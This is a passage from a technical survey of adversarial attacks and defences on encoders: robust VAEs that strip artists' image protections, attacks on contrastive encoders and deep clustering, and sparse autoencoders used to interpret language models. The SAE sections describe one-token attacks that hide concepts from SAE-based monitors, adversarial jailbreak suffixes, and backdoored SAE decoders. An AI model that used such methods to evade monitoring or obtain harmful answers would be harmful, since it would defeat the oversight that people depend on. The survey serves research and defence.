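The VAE encoder can also be made more robust without replacing the rest of the generator. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this for Stable Diffusion in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. Their method, SRL-VAE, uses adversarial training to make the encoder smoother.

For each training image, 10 steps of PGD look for the perturbation of up to 8 levels that most damages the reconstruction. The encoder then learns to minimise

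$$d\big(D(E(x+\delta)),\,x\big)+a\Big(\|\mu-\mu_0\|_2^2+\|\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma_0^2\|_2^2\Big).$$

The distance $d$ combines squared error and LPIPS. In the second part, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the new encoder's distribution for the unaltered image, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ describe the original encoder's. Keeping the two distributions close lets the existing denoiser and decoder work with the new codes. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 images.

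The first two rows of this table measure how well the VAE reconstructs unaltered ImageNet photographs. The other rows compare edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals.

| Measure | Original encoder | SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, PSNR (higher is better) | 23.5 dB | 24.5 dB |
| Reconstruction, FID (lower is better) | 3.71 | 3.09 |
| Edits of PhotoGuard pictures, FID | 221.1 | 68.4 |
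| Edits of Mist pictures, FID | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Edits of Glaze pictures, FID | 86.4 | 57.3 |

SRL-VAE greatly weakened PhotoGuard and Mist. It also weakened Glaze, which had disturbed the edits less to begin with. Reconstructions of ordinary images improved on most measures, though LPIPS became slightly worse. This improvement is surprising because adversarial training had reduced quality in flows and neural codecs. Part of the gain may come from the extra training itself, since the comparison is with the encoder before that training.

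Changing the weight $a$ does involve a trade-off. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 improved the reconstruction of PhotoGuard pictures from 27.2 to 28.4 dB. Removing the second part altogether worsened the FID of ordinary reconstructions on another dataset from 7.9 to 15.5.

Lee and colleagues call SRL-VAE the first adversarial training method designed for VAEs, but Cemgil and colleagues had trained VAE encoders on attacked images in 2020. The SRL-VAE editing tests used the same protected pictures for both encoders, so they show that existing protections fail against the new encoder, but they don't measure how well it would resist a perturbation designed for it.

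SRL-VAE also resisted Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong meaning of a word and, for example, draws a car when asked for a cake. A model developer would regard Nightshade as an attack, while an artist might use it to discourage people from training on their work, and a robust encoder blocks it in either case.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, adapted the VAE to protected pictures by training a few additional weights. CAT stands for contrastive adversarial training, but the method minimises an ordinary reconstruction error and is not a form of contrastive learning. They tested it against nine kinds of protection, using photographs of five people from each of two datasets. They adapted the encoder and decoder separately and together to show which part matters. These are the average scores over the nine protections on one of the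 datasets, CelebA-HQ. Higher scores mean that the protection worked less well.

| Part adapted | Likeness to the person | Quality of the face image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Decoder only | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Encoder only | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Adapting only the decoder improved image quality somewhat but did almost nothing to restore the likeness, as expected if the encoder had already lost it. In another experiment, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion on a single picture until the model had memorised it. The model learned the distorted code of a protected picture about as accurately as the code of a clean one. The denoiser can evidently learn from protected pictures, but it learns the wrong content because the encoder gives it a distorted code.

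### Whether people can rely on these tools

Salman and colleagues wanted the tools to make misuse harder, not impossible, since someone with enough skill could always alter a photograph by hand. A protection that an expert can defeat may still stop a casual user with a standard program.

Many artists also have few alternatives to Glaze. More than 95% of the artists Shan and colleagues surveyed posted their work online, and 53% of these had removed some of it or expected to post less because of AI imitation. Over half of that group thought doing so would seriously harm their careers. Lawsuits take years and are hard to enforce across borders, whereas Glaze took about a minute per picture on a graphics processor, or seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

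The main difficulty is that the artist has to act first. Once other people have copied a picture, its owner can't update the perturbation in their copies, but they can wait for a better model or choose a different one. *IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) weakened both PhotoGuard and Glaze in the year those tools appeared, and a simple redesign of the protections did not solve the problem. Shan and colleagues had reported success rates above 85% against countermeasures, but they could test only the ones they thought of. Xue and Chen later found that most existing protections were easy to bypass. Hönig, Rando and colleagues concluded in 2024 that adversarial perturbations cannot reliably protect artists.

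Artists have some protection against companies that collect pictures in bulk, because cleaning every picture in a huge dataset takes a lot of computation. A robust encoder removes this advantage because it handles protected pictures without extra work on each one. Developers may adopt such encoders just to get better images or to resist poisoned data, without intending to harm artists.

Salman and colleagues recognised in 2023 that a perturbation might not work on future models. They proposed that developers offer protection tools themselves and train later models to keep responding to old perturbations, with the law compelling them if necessary. Without this, a perturbation can make posting a picture less risky for a while, but it is a poor reason to post one the owner would otherwise keep private.

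Attacks by Demchenko and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that encoders are still vulnerable, and researchers are trying to make protection last longer. Larger changes to the pixels survive JPEG compression better but leave visible noise, so *DCT-Shield* (2025) alters an image's frequency components instead.

Lack of access to the model has become another obstacle. Most of the tests above used 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), most of the strongest image editors are now available only through an online interface, and earlier work had not solved the problem of protecting pictures from them. An artist therefore has to hope that a perturbation made for an open model will also work on a closed one. *MIRAGE* proposes a method designed for these closed editors.

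## Contrastive encoders and deep clustering

Many encoders, unlike those in image generators, have no decoder, and people use their codes to classify, search or group images. An attack on such an encoder changes which images have similar codes. Many programs may also rely on the same public encoder, so one perturbation can affect all of them.

### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise altered copies of the same image. For each image $x$, training makes two copies, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, by randomly cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. These two copies form a positive pair and should get similar codes. Copies of different images form negative pairs and should get dissimilar codes. For one copy, the loss is

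$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s^-_k/\tau}} .$$

Here $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between the codes of the positive pair, and $s^-_k$ is the similarity to the $k$-th negative. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is a softmax probability, as in a classifier, but the correct answer is the other copy of the same image. SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, trains with this loss.

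With one negative image and a temperature of 0.5, a copy whose similarity is 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the negative has a loss of $\log(1+e^{(0.1-0.9)/0.5})$, or about 0.18. An attacker perturbs the copy until its similarity to its partner falls to 0.2 and its similarity to the negative rises to 0.7, which raises the loss to 1.31. The attacker uses no label, just as Sabour and colleagues did not need one to match a guide image's hidden activations.

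### Adversarial training without labels

In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) used PGD to maximise the contrastive loss within a max-norm limit. Their training method, RoCL, treats the attacked copy as an additional positive, so the encoder learns to give it nearly the same code as the clean copies. Later work applied the same idea to the encoders of diffusion models.

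To measure robustness, the researchers froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its codes and attacked the two together. Only the classifier's training used labels. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels out of 255. TRADES is a supervised form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's answers for clean and attacked images.

| Training method | Labels for the encoder | No attack | Attacked |
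|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | Yes | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| Supervised adversarial training (PGD) | Yes | 81.6% | 44.5% |
| TRADES | Yes | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| SimCLR | No | 91.3% | 0.6% |
| RoCL | No | 83.7% | 40.3% |
| RoCL, linear classifier trained on attacked images | No | 80.4% | 47.7% |

RoCL came close to the supervised methods and did better against some kinds of attack that none of the models had been trained on. When the attack limited the sum of the pixel changes instead of the largest change, RoCL's accuracy was 76% at the larger budget, compared with 56% for supervised adversarial training and 54% for TRADES.

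Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the loss used to generate the adversarial training examples. It fell to 9.3% when Kim and colleagues used only the cosine similarity to the partner. The squared distance between codes gave 40.1%, almost as high as the contrastive loss, so the attack does not have to involve the negatives.

Kim and colleagues also tested their label-free adversarial examples on the supervised models. The examples reduced the PGD-trained model's accuracy to 47%, almost as low as a direct attack did. But doubling the perturbation budget made no further difference, which suggests that much of the drop came from the random crops and colour changes rather than the perturbation.

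In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used label-free training as a starting point for supervised training. Their method, ACL, perturbs both copies of each image. The best version adds the contrastive loss for the clean pair to the loss for the attacked pair. Clean and attacked images produce features with different averages and spreads, so the network keeps separate normalisation settings for each but shares all other weights.

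The researchers then fine-tuned the network with labels, using TRADES. On CIFAR-10, this gave 52.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.4% from a random starting point and 49.8% with the previous best pre-training method. The advantage was much larger when only 1% of the training images had labels. ACL then reached 50.7%, compared with 30.5% for a leading semi-supervised method without pre-training.

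In later tests, these encoders were only slightly less accurate under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, than under PGD. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoCL's accuracy fell from 43.6% under PGD to 40.8% under AutoAttack, and ACL's from 41.2% to 39.8%. The encoders' robustness therefore does not seem to come from hidden gradients.

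*Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022) points out that adversarial training can have benefits other than robustness. Some methods perturb the codes of the negatives instead of the images, which makes the training task harder and can improve accuracy on ordinary images. At the time of the survey, it was still an open question how robustness on the training task relates to accuracy on later tasks.

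### Whether negatives make encoders fragile

Contrastive training uses no labels, so it treats photographs of two different dogs as a negative pair. In the example above, suppose the other image is also a dog and has a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.1. The loss rises from 0.18 to 0.60, and training reduces it by moving the two dogs' embeddings apart.

Gupta and colleagues argued that these false negatives make contrastive encoders more vulnerable. If training pushes the codes of all images apart, they spread almost evenly over the latent space. Images of the same class then form loose groups close to other classes, so a small perturbation can move an image across a class boundary.

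They tested this by training networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. In one version, the contrastive loss used labels to pull together all images of a class. In that version, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class, compared with 1.19 times in the version without labels. Under AutoAttack with a budget of one level, accuracy was 24.3% for the version with labels and 13.7% for the one without.

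Results on ImageNet also supported the argument. With a budget of a quarter of an intensity level, PGD reduced SimCLR's accuracy from 69% to 11%, and that of an ordinary supervised network from 77% to 28%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 33% for BYOL, a label-free method that uses no negatives, and 12% for SwAV, which also uses no negative pairs but still spreads its codes evenly.

The proposed remedy leaves out negatives whose codes are too similar to the image's own. The threshold starts high and falls during training, as the similarities become more reliable. This remedy raised SimCLR's accuracy under AutoAttack from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half of the gap to the supervised version.

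In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven label-free models with a supervised one and reached a different conclusion. MoCoV3, a contrastive model, was the most robust on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 74.6% to an average of 40.5% over several attacks, while the supervised network's fell from 76.1% to 34.5%. But SwAV, another of the label-free models, lost a larger share of its accuracy than the supervised network did.

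Differences in architecture may explain part of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCoV3 only as a vision transformer, and Çağatan and colleagues found it less robust in that form than as a convolutional network. They also found that three successive versions of MoCo lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy under attack, although all three are contrastive. They attribute the improvement mainly to extra layers used during training. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that false negatives may still do harm, but they do not determine how robust a contrastive encoder is.

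Any advantage of label-free training also depends on the task. When the researchers used the same encoders to locate objects or label every pixel, all the models lost roughly three quarters or more of their performance under attack.

### Attacking everything built on a shared encoder

Training a good encoder is expensive, so many developers download a public one and train only a small classifier on its codes. Because the classifier's only input is the code, a perturbation that moves the code far enough from its usual position can make the classifier fail, whatever its task.

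*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an attack that exploits this. It uses the public encoder to create a single perturbation or patch that works on many images. The attacker doesn't need to know which data the encoder was trained on or what the developer will use it for. AdvEncoder is untargeted, but *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) introduced a targeted version.

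Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, proposed a defence called ZePAD. It combines three encoders, each with its own classifier. Two are public encoders from different training methods, which the defender fine-tunes on adversarial examples. The defender trains the third privately on clean images. If an encoder's classifier gives its top class a probability of $m$, its vote has a weight proportional to

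$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)} .$$

A classifier with $m=0.9$ has $c=2.99$, while one with $m=0.5$ has $c=0.5$, so the more confident one counts about six times as much. The researchers expected the private encoder to be more confident on clean images and the fine-tuned ones on attacked images.

One experiment used AdvEncoder with a budget of 10 levels to attack encoders from 11 training methods. The table gives average accuracies for encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

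| Task | No attack, undefended | No attack, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 94% | 22% | 78% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 83% | 83% | 52% | 73% |
| Animals | 89% | 98% | 54% | 88% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63% | 73% | 33% | 62% |
| Traffic signs | 79% | 95% | 17% | 75% |
| House numbers | 66% | 95% | 13% | 87% |

Without a defense, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 79% to 17%, even though the attacker used only CIFAR-10 images.

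ZePAD's gains on clean images probably come in large part from additional training on the task's own data. When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the public encoders on CIFAR-10 and then used the system on images of house numbers, accuracy was 77% without an attack and 59% with one. Both figures are still higher than without the defence, so a developer may not need to repeat the fine-tuning for every task.

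The confidence weights contribute little. In one comparison, averaging the three classifiers' answers gave 76% accuracy under attack, compared with 78% with the weights. In another test, adding the extra encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy from 35% to 59%, perhaps because the perturbation was designed for only one encoder. Fine-tuning then raised it to 75%.

Lei and colleagues also report a "white-box" test in which the attacker knows both public encoders. ZePAD kept an average accuracy of 52% to 89%, depending on the task. But the attacker lacked the private encoder and did not optimise against the whole system. Training substitute networks, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet, might defeat ZePAD too. Larger perturbations also weakened the defence. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy for five of the training methods fell from 79% at a budget of 10 levels to 58% at 16.

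### Matching a target without showing it

CLIP applies contrastive learning to images and text, training an encoder for each so that a photograph and its caption have similar codes. An attacker can perturb an image until its code resembles that of a description such as "a dog". The high similarity is not independent evidence that the image now conveys "dog", because the attack maximises it directly and it would rise even if no other model detected a dog in the image. Kos and colleagues had a similar problem with the classifier that scored their attacks.

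Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested whether a separate model could recognise the target. Their judge was an ordinary supervised ImageNet classifier. For a target class $a$, they calculated the margin

$$m_a=z_a-\log\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{c\neq a}\,e^{z_c}\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the judge's logit for class $c$. The score is the increase in this margin caused by the attack, minus the average increase for 16 randomly chosen classes. If the target's margin rises by 3 and the others rise by 1 on average, the score is 2. The subtraction prevents an attack from getting credit for merely confusing the judge.

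To give the scores a scale, the researchers blended each original image equally with a real photograph of the target. These blends set a reference level of 5.37. The researchers preregistered this level, their methods and their main predictions before running the main experiments.

The experiment compared six encoders: ordinary CLIP, four adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES), and SigLIP, which uses a different contrastive loss. The attack raised the image's similarity to the target description and lowered its similarity to the correct one. Each test used 300 image-target pairs. These are the results with the largest attack budget, 64 levels out of 255.

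| Encoder | Adversarial fine-tuning | Similarity to target | Judge's score | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2% |
| SigLIP | No | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1% |
| FARE | Yes | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18% |
| TRADES | Yes | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21% |
| PMG | Yes | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26% |
| TeCoA | Yes | 0.32 | 4.98 | 27% |

The attack on ordinary CLIP achieved the highest similarity but added almost nothing to the image that the judge could recognise. Attacks on the robust encoders got much higher scores from the judge. One explanation is that an ordinary encoder reacts to faint patterns that mean nothing to other models, while an attack on a robust encoder has to add visible features of the target. Yang and Zhou did not test this, and the existing encoders they used may also differ in ways other than robustness.

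With a budget of 4 levels, all six scores were below 0.4. The large differences therefore appeared only with perturbations well above the 8 levels common in attacks on classifiers.

No encoder reached the reference level, but when the researchers measured it again on other images, they got 4.65, which PMG and TeCoA would have passed. They therefore left open whether the attacks on these two encoders recover the target as well as an equal blend does.

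A stronger attack on CLIP, using 100 steps of PGD, raised the similarity to 0.63 but did not improve the judge's score. The score was 0.61, compared with 0.75 for the original 20-step attack in the same tests.

Yang and Zhou found almost no rank correlation (0.03) between similarity and score across six encoders. They had predicted that the two rankings would be reversed, as they were in an initial comparison of CLIP, FARE and TeCoA. SigLIP had both the lowest similarity and the lowest score, and without it the correlation would have been −0.7.

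Within a single robust encoder, images whose similarity to the target rose more also tended to get higher scores from the judge, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlation was close to zero. A researcher therefore can't use similarity to compare attacks on different encoders, or to show that an attack on ordinary CLIP has added the target to the picture.

### Making clusters collapse

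Deep clustering uses a neural network to sort images into groups without labels. Recent methods often build on contrastive learning. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every cluster and assigns the image to the most likely one.

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attacked six such models. Their attacker has the dataset and can query the model for its cluster probabilities, but does not know which model it is. If $C(x)$ is the list of probabilities for an image, the attacker solves

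$$\max_{\delta}\;\|C(x)-C(x+\delta)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

The researchers trained another network to produce the perturbations instead of solving this separately for each image. They measured the damage with normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if the clusters match the true classes exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | STL-10, before | STL-10, after |
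|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| MiCE | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| NNM | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| SCAN | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| SPICE | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| RUC | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

Most of the attacked images ended up in a few clusters. SPICE put most of the STL-10 images in the cluster that had contained cats. Perturbations made for one model often worked on others, though not between SPICE and CC.

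Chhabra and colleagues describe the number of queries as minimal, but training the attack network took at least 2,000 batches of 256 images, or more than half a million in total. A service that limits queries could make this difficult. Once trained, the network can perturb new images without further queries.

Neither of the defences they tried worked. The first, RUC, adds adversarial training to another clustering model, but its designers had considered only simple attacks borrowed from supervised learning. Defeating RUC took somewhat larger perturbations, but its NMI on CIFAR-10 still fell from 0.83 to 0.26. The second, SSD, is an anomaly detector that also trains without labels. It caught about 12% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100. The researchers did not try to evade SSD, so an attacker who did might succeed even more often.

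They also tested Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. It returns only the final groups, not the probabilities, so they trained a CC model on a public collection of faces, perturbed photographs to attack that model, and sent them to Face++. With 10 photographs of each of 28 people, the service's average NMI fell from about 0.97 to 0.62. The substitute model had trained on the same collection these photographs came from, with hundreds of photographs of each person, so an attacker with fewer pictures of them might do less damage.

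## Sparse autoencoders used to interpret language models

People read the codes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whereas contrastive encoders produce codes for other software to use. Researchers train an SAE on the internal activations of a language model, aiming for a code in which each entry corresponds to a recognisable concept. They use the SAE to study what the model represents, and it could also help to monitor the model for harmful behaviour. An attacker might therefore try to change the SAE's code without changing the model's behaviour.

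### From activations to concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer produces a vector of activations $h$ for every token. The individual numbers in this vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more features than the vector has dimensions, so the features have to share them. An SAE tries to separate the features again:

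$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

An SAE's code $z$ is much larger than its input, unlike the codes of the other autoencoders described so far. Google's Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token, and one SAE for it has a code with about 131,000 entries, called features. The function $\phi$ prevents simple copying by setting most entries to zero. Some SAEs keep only the $k$ largest entries, and others set every entry below a threshold to zero. The features that remain nonzero are active. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

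A small change in a feature's value can change which features are active. Suppose an SAE keeps only its strongest features and has one place left for two features with values of 2.01 and 1.99. It keeps the first and sets the second to zero. If an attacker adds 0.03 to the second, the SAE keeps that one at 2.02 and sets the first to zero instead. Someone reading the list of active features would see one concept replaced by another.

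A finite Lipschitz constant would rule out such jumps, but an SAE that keeps the $k$ largest entries does not have one at a tie. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which studies how removing a language model's weights disturbs its SAEs, assumes that trained SAEs have a finite Lipschitz constant. This holds for SAEs that use an ordinary ReLU, where a newly active feature starts close to zero.

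### Changing the reading with one token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked SAEs in four scenarios by changing the text that the language model reads. Each attack could replace one token or add one at the end.

| | All active features | One chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make the active features as different as possible from the original ones | Switch off one of the text's strongest features, or switch on one of its weakest |
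| Targeted | Make the active features resemble those of an unrelated text | Switch on a feature that is active only for the unrelated text, or switch off one that is active only for the original |

To measure how much the whole reading changed, the researchers compared the $k$ strongest features for two texts and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. If 12 of 50 features match, the overlap is 24%. This number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they searched for a new token using a smooth measure of similarity between the codes, then scored the candidates by their actual overlap.

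They tested SAEs for three small open models from 2024: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The texts came from four datasets, each pairing two kinds of text: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and sentences about art and science. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they chose 200 pairs whose readings had little in common. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and took the reading from the end.

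Changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text in many cases. In the untargeted attacks, the overlap with the original reading fell to between 20% and 30%. The attacks could switch more than 60% of the individually chosen features on or off, and their success rate was about 90% for switching features off. They consistently failed only at switching on a text's weakest features, many of which probably never respond to any text. These results are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better.

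Many of the texts were very short, however, and changing one token could alter their meaning. In one example, the headline "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", and its overlap with a headline about a runner rose from 27% to 61%. The new headline no longer concerns sales, so its interpretation should change somewhat. Li and colleagues assumed that the number of changed tokens roughly tracks the change in meaning, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

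The synonym test gives a better baseline. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, between 66% and 73% of the active features stayed the same. Ordinary rewording therefore also changes which features are active, though much less than an attack does. The synonym replacements never switched the individually chosen features on or off.

Some attacks also hid a concept that was plainly still present. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to verbs such as "hurled" and "fled". In one sentence, it stopped responding to "hurled" after the researchers replaced the earlier word "several".

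To find out whether the attacks had also changed the language model, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each look for one concept in the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. The attacks raised the share of texts in which a probe missed its concept by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The researchers also read the model's summaries of the texts. Some summaries changed, but they rarely mentioned the new token. This suggests that the model's output stayed broadly the same, although the researchers only read examples and did not measure the change.

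### Whether the SAE or the activations are at fault

The SAE's only input is the activations, so a change in its code must begin with a change in them. The probes still found the concept in the activations, which seems to place the weakness in the SAE, but a probe is easier to keep stable. It has one threshold, and most texts are probably far from it, while an SAE with 131,000 features will usually have some that are close to switching on or off. The same small shift in the activations can therefore leave the probe's answer unchanged but alter the list of active features.

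Other evidence does suggest that the SAE is at fault. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that separate training runs are likely to produce different sets of concepts and different codes, so part of an interpretation depends on the training run and not on the language model. The paper proposes changes to the SAE's design and training that make the results more stable. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different fault, in which a specific feature displaces a general one that should also be active. Randomly replacing tokens during training reduced this problem and improved results on unfamiliar data, though this is a different test from a deliberate attack.

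In deeper layers of the language model, targeted attacks became less effective and untargeted ones more effective. Li and colleagues attribute the decline in targeted attacks' effectiveness to differences between the model's layers, not to the SAEs.

If the fault is in the SAE, its reading can be wrong even though the model is working normally. Someone could hide a harmful request from a monitor while the model still processed it correctly and answered it. A better SAE, or a probe trained for the particular concept, might solve this. If the activations themselves have changed, the reading may accurately describe a model that is misprocessing the input, and the remedy is to make the model more robust. In both cases, if a request's author might want to hide the harm, an inactive "harmful request" feature is weak evidence that the request is harmless. A researcher would need to confirm the reading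 with another method, such as checking the model's answer.

An SAE that works well on average can still be open to attack. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and uses the resulting predictions to prove an upper limit on the original model's average prediction error. A tight limit shows that the SAE's code keeps most of the information the model needs. But the limit applies to text drawn at random from one source, so it does not cover text chosen by an attacker. It also does not show whether people have labelled the features correctly.

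### Inserting an SAE into the model

An SAE normally leaves the language model's computation unchanged. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted one into the model, so that the later layers received the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of $h$. They tested whether this protects against adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply.

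The table shows how often six models gave a harmful answer. A white-box attack generated the suffixes by following the gradient, including through the SAE when it targeted a modified model.

| Model | No suffix, original model | No suffix, with SAE | Suffix made for original, original model | Suffix made for original, with SAE | Suffix made for modified model, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
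| Gemma 2 2B | 14% | 8% | 53% | 7% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 2% | 77% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53% | 34% | 75% | 39% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 26% | 50% | 23% | 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 10% | 43% | 18% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 16% | 53% | 10% | 16% |

On average, suffixes made for the models they attacked succeeded 59% of the time against the original models and 23% of the time against the modified ones.

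The second figure probably overstates the protection. On both Llama models, suffixes made with full knowledge of the SAE did worse than suffixes made without it, and worse than no suffix at all, which is a common sign of a weak attack. Saiyed and colleagues argue that the SAE does not hide the gradient, because the attack can compute it, but a computable gradient can still lead the attack to weak suffixes. If the attacker uses whichever option in the table works best, the SAE lowers the success rate by between 44% and 70%, depending on the model.

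A longer search might reduce the benefit further. When the researchers tripled the number of search steps, the success rate of suffixes made for the modified Llama 3 8B rose from 24% to 64% against the original model. They did not report how well these stronger suffixes worked against the modified model. The longer search did not make suffixes made for the original model any more successful against the modified one.

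The other tests are less informative. A second white-box attack, which does not use gradients, succeeded 20% of the time on the original models, less often than requests with no suffix (31%), so its drop to 10% with the SAE is weak evidence that the SAE helps. On a collection of ready-made attack prompts, the benefit depended on how the researchers identified harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers fell from 23% to 16% according to one classifier and from 45% to 41% according to another, but a simple check for refusals showed no improvement.

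The protection was stronger when fewer features were active. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes made for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with an average of 11 active features, 14.4% with 68 and 21.2% with 310. Earlier layers also gave more protection in that model, where the success rate was 0.9% with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35, compared with 77.3% without an SAE. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the rate was 32% at layer 3 and zero at layer 7, and the SAE gave no protection at layer 23.

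These comparisons used only attacks made for the original model. A very sparse reconstruction might also make the model's answers incoherent, and an incoherent answer would count as a failed attack. Saiyed and colleagues recommend inserting SAEs at intermediate layers because inserting one very early or late can change how the model responds to ordinary harmful requests.

The researchers suggest that the SAE acts as a bottleneck. Reconstructing from a few features loses some detail, which may include part of what the attack relies on, much as MagNet's autoencoders removed some perturbations from images. On Llama 3 8B, the search for a suffix also ended with a 31% higher loss when the SAE was in place. The features activated by successful suffixes had an average overlap of 0.36, hardly more than the 0.33 among random texts. The researchers concluded that successful attacks tend to activate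 the same features because suffixes overlapped much less with random text, at 0.09.

These results are compatible with the attacks by Li and colleagues, because the attackers had different aims. An attacker who wants to falsify a reading only has to change which features are active. If two competing features have similar directions in the decoder, swapping them changes the label a person reads but has little effect on the reconstruction. An attacker who wants a harmful answer needs a change that survives the reconstruction and then steers all the later layers. The same SAE can therefore make the model harder for an attacker to control and still give a misleading reading.

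An SAE inserted into a model also has to come from a trusted source. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who tampers with the SAE's decoder can alter the model's behaviour without changing which features the encoder outputs for given activations.

SAEs can also be used to detect attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses their features to flag adversarial images sent to models that process both pictures and text. The detector worked well on the kinds of images used to develop it, but all the methods tested had serious difficulty moving between everyday and specialised images, such as medical ones.

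### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

The activations themselves may be fragile because of superposition. Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $f_i$ of length 1 and a strength $a_i$, so that $h=\sum_i a_i f_i$. Measuring feature $j$ along its own direction gives

$$f_j^{\mathsf T}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,f_j^{\mathsf T}f_i .$$

The sum is interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the measurement, ten times the effect of raising feature $j$ itself by 0.05. Many tiny pixel changes add up similarly in the linear unit described by Goodfellow and colleagues.

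*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, but was cautious about how much this explains adversarial vulnerability in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition may be the main cause. Their toy model is itself an autoencoder, which compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and rebuilds them. When they made the features rarer in the training data, the model packed in more of them and its reconstructions became easier to attack. Adversarial training, by contrast, reduced superposition. The one exception to the pattern was a dip in vulnerability when the model arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

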